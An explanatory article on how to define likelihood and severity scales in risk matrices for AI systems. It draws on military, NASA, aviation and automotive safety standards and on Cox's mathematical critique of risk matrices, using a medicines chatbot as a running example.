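# Defining likelihood and severity scales in risk matrices for AI systems

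## What a risk matrix is and what its two scales measure

A risk matrix is a table that organisations use to decide which possible harms deserve attention first. One axis shows how likely a harm is, and the other shows how severe it would be. Each cell carries a rating such as "low" or "high", sometimes with an instruction about who must act and how soon. Many people call it a heat map because the cells are usually coloured. The US Department of Defense included a five-by-four version in its system safety standard in 1984, and shipping and the offshore oil industry have their own matrices.

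AI companies have begun to use risk matrices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them among the tools for analysing AI risk and notes that some developers include basic ones in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out how companies will handle the most serious risks from their models. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from their models, and the Code lists a risk matrix as one acceptable format for these estimates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

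A risk matrix works only if its users agree on what each level means. If one engineer uses "unlikely" for an event she expects once a century and another uses it for an event he expects once a year, they will give the same rating to likelihoods that differ by a factor of 100.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, defines terms for the committees that write safety standards. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard can lead to harm through a hazardous situation, in which people or things are exposed to the hazard, and a hazardous event, which can cause the harm.

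If a chatbot that answers questions about medicines tends to produce wrong doses, that tendency is a hazard. A parent who asks it how much of a drug to give a child has entered a hazardous situation. A reply with ten times the right dose is a hazardous event, and the poisoning of the child is the harm. Some AI writers use other terms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses "risk source" where other standards use "hazard".

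Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording (European Commission, *Article 3*). Likelihood, the first axis of the matrix, is how probable or frequent a defined harmful event is for a stated unit, such as one use or one year. Severity, the second axis, is how bad the harm is if the event happens. Some sources call it impact or consequence.

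According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the chatbot, these are how often parents ask about doses, how often the answer is wrong, and how often a parent or pharmacist notices the error in time. A laboratory test of the model usually measures only how often the answer is wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes most published AI risk estimates for measuring only what a model can do. It treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, which must also include a likelihood and an amount of harm.

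Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick explained the idea with the example of crossing an ocean, which is a hazard. The risk is great in a rowboat but small in the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. Safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. A rating therefore needs a note of whether it describes the chatbot before or after the company added a safeguard, such as a filter on dosage questions.

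The AI Act and Guide 51 share a definition of risk but differ on what counts as harm. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial, and none of these three rights appears in Guide 51's definition of harm. If an AI company copies its severity scale from product safety, the scale will not cover a discriminatory hiring decision. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) adds that the Act leaves "probability", "severity" and even "combination" open to interpretation, and that neither the legislator nor the Commission has presented a method for calculating risk.

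### Three questions behind every entry

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each answer fills one place in a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* a measure of the damage. The risk of an activity is then the whole set of triplets:

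*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

A risk matrix has axes only for likelihood (*p*) and severity (*x*). The scenario has to be written down before anyone can place it on the matrix, and if the description is vague, two raters may place different scenarios under the same name.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. Multiplication gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same risk whenever their products match, but they thought these were "clearly not the same thing at all". A matrix avoids this problem as long as its users can still see each risk's row and column, which they can't if only the rating is reported.

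They also separated two meanings of likelihood. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, which one can in principle count. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of confidence, which people can also hold about an event that has never happened. To give such numbers a common meaning, they proposed a lottery basket with coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is then the confidence one has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. A likelihood scale for AI has to accommodate both meanings, because logs can show how often a system gives wrong answers, but there is no such record for a first-of-its-kind catastrophe.

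### Reading a five-by-five matrix

The table below is an invented but typical matrix with five levels on each axis.

| Likelihood | Severity 1: Negligible | Severity 2: Minor | Severity 3: Moderate | Severity 4: Major | Severity 5: Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5: Almost certain** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| **4: Likely** | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
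| **3: Possible** | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| **2: Unlikely** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **1: Rare** | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |

The procedure comes from Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian edition of the international standard IEC 31010, with identical content. The rater starts with severity and chooses the description that best fits the harm. Suppose a child's stay in hospital counts as "major", level 4. The rater then asks how likely *that consequence* is. Wrong doses may be "likely", but most will be noticed by parents or do no lasting damage, so a hospital stay may be only "unlikely", level 2. The cell where column 4 meets row 2 gives "medium". A rater who used the likelihood of a wrong dose instead would have used row 4 and got "high".

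One event can also lead to several outcomes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the example of a fire, which may hurt nobody or kill many people, and says it can be difficult to choose which pair of likelihood and severity to plot. Plotting every outcome separately leads to what the Ministry calls "accident splitting", where each outcome looks like a smaller risk because it is less likely than the event as a whole.

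The ratings in the cells are a policy choice. In the table above, a rare but extreme harm is "high" and an almost certain but negligible one is "medium", so the design gives extra weight to severity. Standards Malaysia allows designers to give extra weight to either axis or to neither. Gasiola and colleagues find that the AI Act similarly emphasizes severity, since it prohibits certain practices because of their severity, with probability a secondary factor, if it is a factor at all.

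### Screening, ranking and deciding what is acceptable

The requirements for a risk matrix's scales depend on what the organisation uses it for. Screening is the least demanding use. A team that has listed two hundred ways a system could go wrong needs to decide which to study further, and the UK Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project for this "coarse sift". Broad levels and rough estimates are enough for screening, provided no serious risk is missed. The levels therefore have to cover the full range of plausible outcomes, and a team unsure between two levels should choose the higher one.

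Ranking is harder because every risk has to be in the right order. All the likelihoods must use the same unit, and all the scenarios must be about equally detailed, or accident splitting will change the order. The Ministry considers matrices good for comparing issues within one system but warns against comparing ratings across systems, which may differ in how many people they expose and how heavily people use them. For example, a chatbot with a thousand users and one with a hundred million could use the same matrix and still have ratings that can't be compared. Even within one system, a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order, for mathematical reasons that a later section explains.

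Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is the most demanding use of a matrix, because ranking risks doesn't show whether all, some or none of them are tolerable. The levels need anchors, which are numbers or descriptions that define what belongs in each level, and somebody has to justify the line between acceptable and unacceptable cells. According to Standards Malaysia, if an organisation would tolerate its worst harm at some very low likelihood, the lowest level of the likelihood scale has to reach down to that likelihood. Otherwise the matrix will rate every activity that could cause that harm as intolerable, whatever safeguards it has. Standards Malaysia also asks designers to remember that several separate risks can lead to the same worst harm.

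Authorities differ on how far to trust a matrix when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Standards Malaysia accepts it as an aid in judging whether a risk is "broadly acceptable". The UK Ministry of Defence uses it to decide which level of management must review and accept a risk, but not to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories may express a risk estimate as a matrix, but they determine acceptability separately, normally with measurable tiers of model capability and with a safety margin for uncertainty. This separation makes sense because acceptability is partly a moral question. ISO/IEC ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, and Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a company's safety engineers or managers should not settle the moral part alone.

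### Ordinal and logarithmic scales

An ordinal scale gives order and nothing else. The one below, for harm to a person's health, is an illustration.

| Level | Severity of injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | Discomfort, no treatment |
| 2 | First aid |
| 3 | Hospital treatment, full recovery |
| 4 | Permanent disability |
| 5 | Death |

On an ordinal scale, level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Numbering the five levels 1, 2, 7, 40 and 900 would convey the same information, because only the order matters. Ordinal scales suit harms that have no natural unit. Gasiola and colleagues recommend them for fundamental rights because freedom of expression is hard to value in euros, yet courts regularly decide which of two interferences with rights is more serious.

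On a logarithmic scale each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. With a factor of ten, and a lower edge of *a* for level 1, level *k* runs from *a* × 10ᵏ⁻¹ to *a* × 10ᵏ. Here *a* is 0.001% per year:

| Level | Probability of the harm in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 4 | 1% to 10% |
| 5 | 10% to 100% |

Standards Malaysia advises that each level on a scale will generally need to be ten times the one before, and that scales with numbers should state their units. With tenfold steps, five levels cover a hundred-thousandfold range, whereas five equal likelihood levels of 20 percentage points would put nearly every serious accident in the lowest level. Tenfold steps are coarse, however. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that when both axes use them, the risks inside a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

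### Predefined criteria: an example from an AI catalogue

Raters need the anchors before they see the risks, since people who choose the boundaries afterwards can choose the answer too. Gipiškis and colleagues, writing for the AI Standards Lab, a group that drafts text for AI safety standards, call such anchors "predefined criteria" and illustrate them in their catalogue of risk management measures:

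| Level | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Mild inconvenience to the user |
| 2–4 | Not given | Not given |
| 5 | Over 90% | A fatality, or financial damage above $10 million |

The catalogue gives its scale in passing, as an example, and fixing the ends first is sound practice. The New Zealand government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* (Digital.govt.nz) recommends writing down the worst credible impact and the lowest impact of concern, then defining every point between them. Standards Malaysia leaves the middle of its sample scales blank so that nobody can copy them without thinking. However, an organisation that adopted the catalogue's scale unchanged would soon have problems.

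Raters would disagree first about the middle levels. A harm with a 25% likelihood belongs somewhere in levels 2 to 4. A rater who divides the span from 1% to 90% into three equal widths would put it in level 2, while a colleague who divides the span into three equal ratios, as on a logarithmic scale, would put it in level 4. For severity, they have no guidance on where to put a hospital stay, a wrongful arrest or a leak of medical records. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes all five levels of its severity scale.

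The end levels are also very wide. "Under 1%" covers both one chance in 200 and one in a billion, a difference that matters a great deal when the harm is a death. The top severity level covers both one death and ten thousand. It also gives a death the same rating as a $10 million loss, which an organisation should do only deliberately.

The scale also has no exposure unit or time period, so a rater cannot tell what the percentages refer to. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers generally state a probability per unit of time, such as per year. For AI systems, the choice of unit or period can decide the rating. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a certain harm in any one conversation and holds ten million conversations a year. The likelihood per conversation is 0.0001%, which is level 1. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one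 such harm during the year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, which is level 5.

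## How safety-engineering standards define each level

The AI catalogue's sample scale lacks middle levels, an exposure unit and a time period. Standards for weapons, aircraft and cars show how engineers define these, although the standards were written for machines whose parts fail at measurable rates.

### The US military's severity categories

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets the scales for American weapons and other military systems. It remains the current edition. The department amended it in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists new text about harm to civilians and minor edits, and none of them changes the tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition,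 882F, if the department's standardization council approved. Air Force safety instructions dated 1 May 2026 still referred to 882E (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

The standard has four severity categories, and category 1 is the worst.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Catastrophic** | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
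| **2: Critical** | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| **3: Marginal** | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| **4: Negligible** | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

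A mishap, the standard's word for a harmful accident, belongs in a category if it meets any one entry in that category's row. Monetary loss includes repairs, environmental clean-up, the cost of injuries and any known fines.

The money column is a good model for other scales because its middle levels each cover a tenfold range and every possible sum belongs in exactly one level. The injury column works less well outside a workforce. If a chatbot's wrong advice puts two adults in hospital and both recover, the harm is marginal, because category 2 requires three patients. A child has no work days to lose, so a rater following the wording strictly would call a child's week in hospital negligible. An AI company with children or pensioners among its users needs anchors that don't depend on employment.

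### The US military's probability levels

The table below combines the standard's probability levels with its risk matrix. The last four columns give the rating for each severity category.

| Level | In the life of one item | Numerical example | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Frequent** | Likely to occur often | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
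| **B: Probable** | Will occur several times | 1% to under 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **C: Occasional** | Likely to occur sometime | 0.1% to under 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **D: Remote** | Unlikely, but possible | One in a million to under 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **E: Improbable** | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Under one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
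| **F: Eliminated** | Cannot occur | None | – | – | – | – |

The numbers come from an optional appendix. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often a mishap occurs, and tells raters to use the verbal descriptions when such data are unavailable. A programme that uses numbers must document its definitions. The appendix defines frequency as the number of mishaps divided by a stated exposure, such as missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service.

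The choice of exposure unit affects whether a level's description agrees with its numerical range. The department allows programmes to measure probability over the life of one item. A mishap with an 8% chance of happening in that time falls in the numerical range for "probable", but the department describes "probable" mishaps as happening several times in an item's life. The description and the range agree only when the unit is much shorter than a lifetime. At 8% per year, for example, a vehicle in service for 40 years would have about three such mishaps. An AI company that pairs words with percentages should check that they agree for the exposure unit it uses.

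Level D also covers a thousandfold range, far wider than the two levels above it. NDIA, the American defence industry's association, published conference slides in 2005 that explain why. The committee that chose the numbers did not have enough levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The one-in-a-million limit came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable. These origins give an AI company no reason to adopt the same boundaries for a chatbot.

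A second set of descriptions covers a whole fleet. If a mishap has a 0.05% probability over the life of one vehicle, it is "remote" for that vehicle, but an army with 4,000 of them should expect two such mishaps. The fleet description of "remote" is therefore "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur". The department asks programmes to define the size of the fleet. An AI company likewise has to state whether its "item" is a conversation, a user or the whole deployment, and how many items there are.

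Level F is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a mishap to Level F. By this rule, a chatbot that nearly always refuses to suggest doses still has a dosage hazard, and its developer must rate it from A to E. A catastrophic mishap at any of those levels is rated at least medium risk.

### Equal bands at NASA and flight-hour limits in aviation

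NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017), written for the agency's programme of independent software checks, use five equal bands:

| Level | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1: Not likely | Up to 20% |
| 2: Low likelihood | Above 20%, up to 40% |
| 3: Likely | Above 40%, up to 60% |
| 4: Highly likely | Above 60%, up to 80% |
| 5: Near certainty | Above 80% |

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists the military and NASA levels side by side. If the military's numerical ranges are applied to the same exposure, NASA's levels 2 to 5 all fall within the military's "frequent" level, which begins at 10%, and NASA's level 1 covers all remaining probabilities.

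The two scales serve different purposes. NASA uses its bands mainly to manage projects, where a typical risk is that a review will finish late or over budget. Such events happen at most once, and their odds are often close to even. Each risk also has an earliest and a latest possible date, so raters know which period the percentage covers. An AI company could sensibly use equal bands to rate the chance that a safety test will delay a launch, but not the chance of rare injuries to users. The UK's National Risk Register, which deals with rare emergencies, has unequal bands.

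Civil aviation requires much lower failure rates. Hobbs and Li put the required catastrophic fault rate for civil aircraft electronics at about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which is measured per flight hour. Certification guidance for large aircraft sets a limit per flight hour for each severity class: about 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. If a fleet flies ten million hours a year, a failure that just meets the catastrophic limit will occur about once a century.

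Under this system, engineers classify severity first, then read off the highest likelihood they may allow. A matrix gives the same information if it has a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable cells, but the aviation limits make that line harder to overlook. Flight hours are a suitable unit for aircraft because the danger accumulates while they are in the air. A chatbot can cause harm only when someone is using it, so an AI company would do better to count conversations or completed tasks.

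### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, splits the likelihood side of a risk into two parts. Exposure is how often a car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous. Controllability is whether the driver, or somebody else on the road, could still prevent the accident. Engineers rate both, along with severity:

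| Rank | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: a few times a year for most drivers | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: once a month or more for an average driver | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
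| 4 | – | High: on almost every drive | – |

If no rank is 0, analysts add the ranks for severity, exposure and controllability to get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how strict the development process must be. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, finds the exposure ranks ambiguous. Rank 2 refers to "most drivers", which could mean 51% of them or 99%, while rank 3 refers to an average driver. The border between "a few times a year" and "once a month" is also unclear. Suppose drivers encounter a situation six times a year in which a fault would be fatal and uncontrollable. An engineer who chooses exposure rank 2 gets a total of 8 and ASIL B, while a colleague who chooses rank 3 gets ASIL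 C. This choice can greatly affect development costs. Krisper says that a drop from ASIL D to C alone halves the development effort.

Engineers can also measure exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by its share of driving time. Merging onto a motorway may happen on almost every drive, which is rank 4. But if it takes ten seconds of an hour's journey, it occupies less than 1% of the driving time, which is rank 2 in the standard's examples. For a fatal and uncontrollable fault, the first measure gives ASIL D and the second gives ASIL B. Krisper accepts that both measures have legitimate uses, since some dangers depend on the number of encounters and others on their length. A scale therefore has to specify which measure applies to each kind of hazard.

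Separate ratings for exposure and controllability would help AI developers, because each draws on different evidence. Usage logs can show how often parents ask a chatbot about doses, and a study with parents can show how often they notice a wrong answer. The military matrix combines both into a single probability. The car standard rates controllability separately, but it assumes a driver with ordinary skills, and chatbot users differ in skill. A pharmacist may catch an error that a parent would miss, so a controllability rating for AI should name the group of users it describes.

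### Covering every outcome and comparing unlike losses

The UK Ministry of Defence requires each axis to span every outcome that people consider possible for the system, and typically divides it into three to eight levels. A team therefore has to list its scenarios before it sets the ends of its scales. The military standard's probability levels meet this requirement because they cover every probability from zero to one. Its severity categories technically meet it too, but only because the top category, like the AI catalogue's, has no upper limit.

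The ministry's example of a numerical severity level covers 1 to 10 "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", a unit that counts an injury as a fraction of a death. Further levels could cover 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. For a chatbot with a hundred million users, such levels would separate a fault that harms one family from one that makes it give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks.

Some organisations set a minimum likelihood for the risks they assess. *Guideline for Performing Risk Assessments* (Leitner, 2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, calls a risk "credible" only if it reaches the lowest of five likelihood ranks. This keeps far-fetched possibilities off the list of risks. Whether it is safe depends on how low the first rank begins, because a high cut-off could also exclude an unlikely catastrophe that an organisation ought to track.

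Deaths, lost money and damaged reputations are hard to place on one severity scale. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a single matrix for such different losses only if the organisation can express them in common terms, for example as sums of money. MIL-STD-882E, like the AI catalogue, puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same category, but it does not discuss how much money should count as equivalent to a death.

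NASA gives each risk four consequence scores, for safety, performance, cost and schedule, and uses the highest. If a risk scores 2 for safety, 3 for performance, 3 for cost and 4 for schedule, its consequence score is 4. The rater never has to add lives to dollars, but a 4 for schedule leads to the same priority as a 4 for safety, so whoever wrote the scales has already decided which delays are as serious as which injuries. Leitner has raters first decide whether a risk is to safety, to the mission's technical performance or to the project's budget and schedule.

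An AI company that wants one scale for injuries, wrongful arrests and financial losses should write down why it considers the entries in each row equivalent. If it can't defend that judgment, the scale doesn't meet the ministry's condition, and separate matrices are better.

### How MIL-STD-882E rates software

Probability levels work poorly for software. The Department of Defense says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Mechanics can count how often a type of valve has failed in thousands of identical aircraft. Most software is specific to one application, so it has no comparable record, and engineers cannot estimate its reliability with the methods they use for hardware.

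The department therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has. Engineers choose one of five control categories and combine it with the severity of the worst mishap the software could contribute to. This gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, shown in the last four columns below.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
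|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Autonomous** | Controls hardware that could cause harm, with no planned way to detect a problem and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **2: Semi-autonomous** | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3: Redundant fault-tolerant** | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
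| **4: Influential** | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5: No safety impact** | Controls no such hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do before anyone can judge the risk. The Department of Defense stresses that it is not itself a risk rating, although it looks like one. At index 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth for safety. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or tests.

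If the team leaves out any of the required work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The rule is useful for AI because a company that hasn't tested a dangerous function can't give it a low rating just because nothing has gone wrong so far.

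Once the work is complete, an optional table helps the team rate any remaining defects, largely by counting safeguards. A defect is a high risk if it can lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is serious if one independent safeguard or human action could still prevent the mishap, medium if there are two, and low if there are three. The team can count safeguards by inspecting the system, without estimating a probability, but the count does not measure how well each one works.

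### An AI adviser and an AI agent

Take the medicines chatbot as an example of an AI adviser. A wrong dose could kill a child, so the severity is catastrophic. Because the parent makes the decision, category 4 seems to fit at first. But the standard defines "safety-related" as covering only marginal and negligible harm, which rules out advice that could be fatal. (The matrix still has a cell for category 4 and catastrophic harm, so the standard is not entirely consistent.)

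Category 3 fits better if several independent safeguards would catch a mistake, such as the dose printed on the bottle, a pharmacist's check and a filter that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. If the parent is the only check, no category fits exactly, and the cautious choice is category 2, which includes displays that an operator must act on immediately. The parent may also be a weak safeguard. Hobbs and Li report that people generally start by assuming that automation is perfect, and so trust it too much.

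The criticality index is 3 in category 4, 2 in category 3 and 1 in category 2. The same chatbot could therefore need anything from a partial analysis to a full review of its code, depending on what surrounds it.

Suppose the same AI model runs a hospital's infusion pump and sets doses without asking anyone. If nothing independent can detect a wrong dose and stop the pump, the model is in category 1. Adding a separate device that cuts off the flow in time would move it to category 2. If a mistake could be fatal, the required work stays the same, because both categories give index 1. If the worst outcome is permanent partial disability, the index changes from 1 to 2, and the team may omit the code analysis.

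Hobbs and Li describe a safeguard of this kind already in use on F-16 fighter jets. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System watches the aircraft's path and takes over from the pilot when a crash is imminent. They credit it with saving 13 pilots. They recommend a similar arrangement for neural networks, in which a simple monitor whose workings are fully known checks the commands of a system too complex to verify, and corrects them if necessary.

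Many AI agents control no hardware but might still be able to transfer a hospital's money or delete its patient records. The first two categories mainly describe control of hardware, so a literal reader could place such an agent in category 5, even though the same standard treats a $10 million loss as catastrophic. An AI company that borrows the categories should replace "hardware" with any system through which the agent can cause harm. It should also reconsider the category whenever it gives the agent a new tool or removes a human approval step, since either change can increase the agent's control even if the model stays the same.

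### What transfers to AI systems

An AI company can easily adopt exhaustive levels and stated units, because neither depends on the technology. It can also adopt the Department of Defense's practice of recording a risk's level before mitigation and a target level for afterwards.

Before a programme exposes people to a known hazard, an authority named in department policy must accept the risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree beforehand. This representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people exposed and must be equal in rank to the person accepting the risk. If later accident reports show that the risk is higher or lower than estimated, the authority must accept the revised risk.

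An AI company could let a product manager accept medium risks and reserve high ones for its chief executive. The user representative is harder to replace, because a chatbot's users have no commander to speak for them. An outside safety board or a patients' organisation might take that role for a medical system, but only if it could refuse to accept a risk.

The numerical limits transfer less well to AI, because meeting them often depends on parts failing independently. Hobbs and Li note that most aircraft have three or four copies of important systems, which vote to identify a faulty one. Suppose each of three flight computers fails once in a thousand hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, the aviation limit. Three copies of one AI model will often give the same wrong answer to a misleading question. If they always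 fail together, the chance that all three fail stays at 10⁻³, a million times higher. Hobbs and Li warn that redundancy may not be the best protection against AI failures.

The standard's software rules have a similar weakness. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, points out that MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on AI. He quotes the cover letter to a 2021 draft of 882F, which acknowledges that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always responds to the same input in the same way. The draft included an unfinished criticality index for AI. Code analysis, the extra work required at index 1, also reveals less about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data. Green describes a Navy proposal with fourteen tasks for AI functions, spread over five stages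 from requirements to testing.

NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, argues that developers of an AI system for critical tasks need to define how likely it is to succeed, whereas MIL-STD-882E does not use probability for software. The two positions are compatible because a developer can give an AI model thousands of test questions and count the errors, which provides a failure rate even without a history of use. That rate applies only to the version tested and to questions like those in the test, so it may differ for a new model or a new group of users.

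The military standard defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* harm. Its scales therefore suit cases where a chatbot gives a wrong dose by mistake, but not those where someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning. The likelihood of deliberate harm depends on how many people want to cause it and what other means they have, and records of component failures cannot be used to estimate either. Some AI developers avoid the problem by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities without stating a likelihood.

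## What mathematical analysis shows about ranking risks with a matrix

A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, even when every level has a clear numerical definition. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) demonstrates this error, called rank reversal, mathematically. It also describes range compression, in which risks of very different sizes get the same rating.

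We can only call a matrix's ranking wrong by comparing it with some measure of risk. Cox's analysis uses probability multiplied by severity, often called expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick thought this product hid the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance, and an organisation may have good reasons to give disasters extra weight. Expected loss is still a useful test, because an organisation that departs from it should be able to explain why.

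In the examples below, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst harm on the scale. The levels have equal widths unless otherwise stated.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox asked what conditions a risk matrix must meet to agree at least roughly with expected loss. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, an Eight to Late blog post for project managers, explains his argument step by step.

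His first condition, weak consistency, requires every risk rated High to have a larger expected loss than every risk rated Low. Medium risks may overlap with both.

Under weak consistency, a High cell can never share an edge with a Low one. For example, suppose a Low cell covers severities from 0.4 to 0.6 and the High cell to its right covers severities from 0.6 to 0.8, both for likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6. A risk with a likelihood of 0.59 and a severity of 0.59 is rated Low, with an expected loss of 0.348. A risk with a likelihood of 0.41 and a severity of 0.61 is rated High, with an expected loss of only 0.250. This reversal happens at any edge shared by a High and a Low cell, because lines of equal expected loss slope downwards across the grid, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical.

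High cells can't appear in the left column or the bottom row either. Cells there extend down to a severity or likelihood of zero, so they contain risks with almost no expected loss, less than that of many risks in the Low cell in the bottom left corner. A matrix therefore needs at least three ratings.

The second condition, betweenness, prevents a small change in a risk from moving it straight from Low to High. It requires any line that rises to the right from a Low cell to a High cell to pass through a cell with an intermediate rating. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy this condition, because a line can go from the bottom left cell to the top right cell through the point where all four cells meet.

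The third requirement is consistent colouring. Ideally, risks with the same expected loss would always get the same rating, but a grid can't achieve this because lines of equal expected loss slope across its cells. Cox therefore applied the requirement only to the High and Low ratings. A cell should be High if it contains risks as large as those in other High cells and none as small as those in a Low cell. The rule for Low cells is the reverse. A cell may be Medium only if it lies between a High and a Low cell, or contains some risks larger than those in a High cell and others smaller than those in a Low cell.

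Cox proved that the three conditions together force the whole left column and bottom row to be Low, and keep High out of the second column and the second row from the bottom. For a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three ratings, only one colouring remains. In the smaller matrix, the top right cell is the only High one. The larger matrix looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
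|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75–1** | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **0.5–0.75** | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **0.25–0.5** | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **0–0.25** | Low | Low | Low | Low |

According to Krisper, a five-by-five matrix has two permissible colourings.

Few organisations would want to use the table above, because a 24% chance of the worst possible harm counts as Low in its bottom right cell. The colouring follows from the conditions, so the problem is the equal bands, the lowest of which covers likelihoods from 0% to 25%. Cox's theorem is therefore also a good argument against using equal bands for rare and serious harms.

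### How many pairs of risks a matrix can compare

Cox found that a typical risk matrix can establish which of two randomly chosen hazards is larger in only a small fraction of cases, for example less than 10%. The order is certain only when one hazard is rated High and the other Low. If both have the same rating, picking the larger one is a matter of chance. If only one is rated Medium, the ratings suggest an order, but it may be wrong.

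Eight to Late illustrates this with a two-by-two matrix that has one High cell, two Medium cells and one Low cell. If each risk is equally likely to fall in any of the four cells, 12.5% of pairs (2 × 1/4 × 1/4) consist of one High and one Low risk. Another 37.5% have equal ratings, and in the remaining 50% exactly one risk is Medium. The percentages differ for larger matrices, depending on how many cells carry each rating.

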